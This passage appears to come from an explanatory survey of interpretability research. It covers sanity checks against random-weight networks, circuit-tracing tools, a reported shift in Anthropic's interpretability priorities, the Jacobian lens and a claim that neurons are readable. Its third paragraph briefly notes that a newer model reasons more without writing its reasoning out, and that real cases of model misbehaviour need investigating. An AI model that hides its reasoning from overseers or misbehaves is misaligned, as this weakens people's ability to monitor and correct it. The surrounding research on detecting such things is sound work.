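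The drop between the columns is a warning for this line of research. Roughly one weight in eight in the ordinary models seemed to make sense when judged on the text behind the rules, but almost none of these rules held up. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They argue that researchers should test each explanation against specific alternatives.

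### Priorities at the end of 2026

Attribution graphs are now fairly easy to make. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* page offers tools for models with public weights, and graphs that nobody has analysed yet. But Anthropic's main aim is no longer to map a complete model this way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long worked towards fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

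Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than any failure of the graphs. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text reveals less. The team also has to investigate real cases of misbehaviour, which often depend on what the model was representing when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

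Some newer tools are meant to detect intermediate results but not to explain how the model computes them. One is the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged derivatives to convert a layer's activations into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. On the Dallas prompt, such a tool might show "Texas" in a middle layer, but showing that the answer depended on it would still require an intervention.

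In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that whole networks can be read without substitutes, because most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata worked on the original study of InceptionV1 and now thinks the group misread the model's polysemantic neurons. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to weak tools and a flawed architecture. In a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

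Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, based on months of studying neurons and their connections. The hypothesis fits poorly with the 2023 comparison of nine vision networks, none of which was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.
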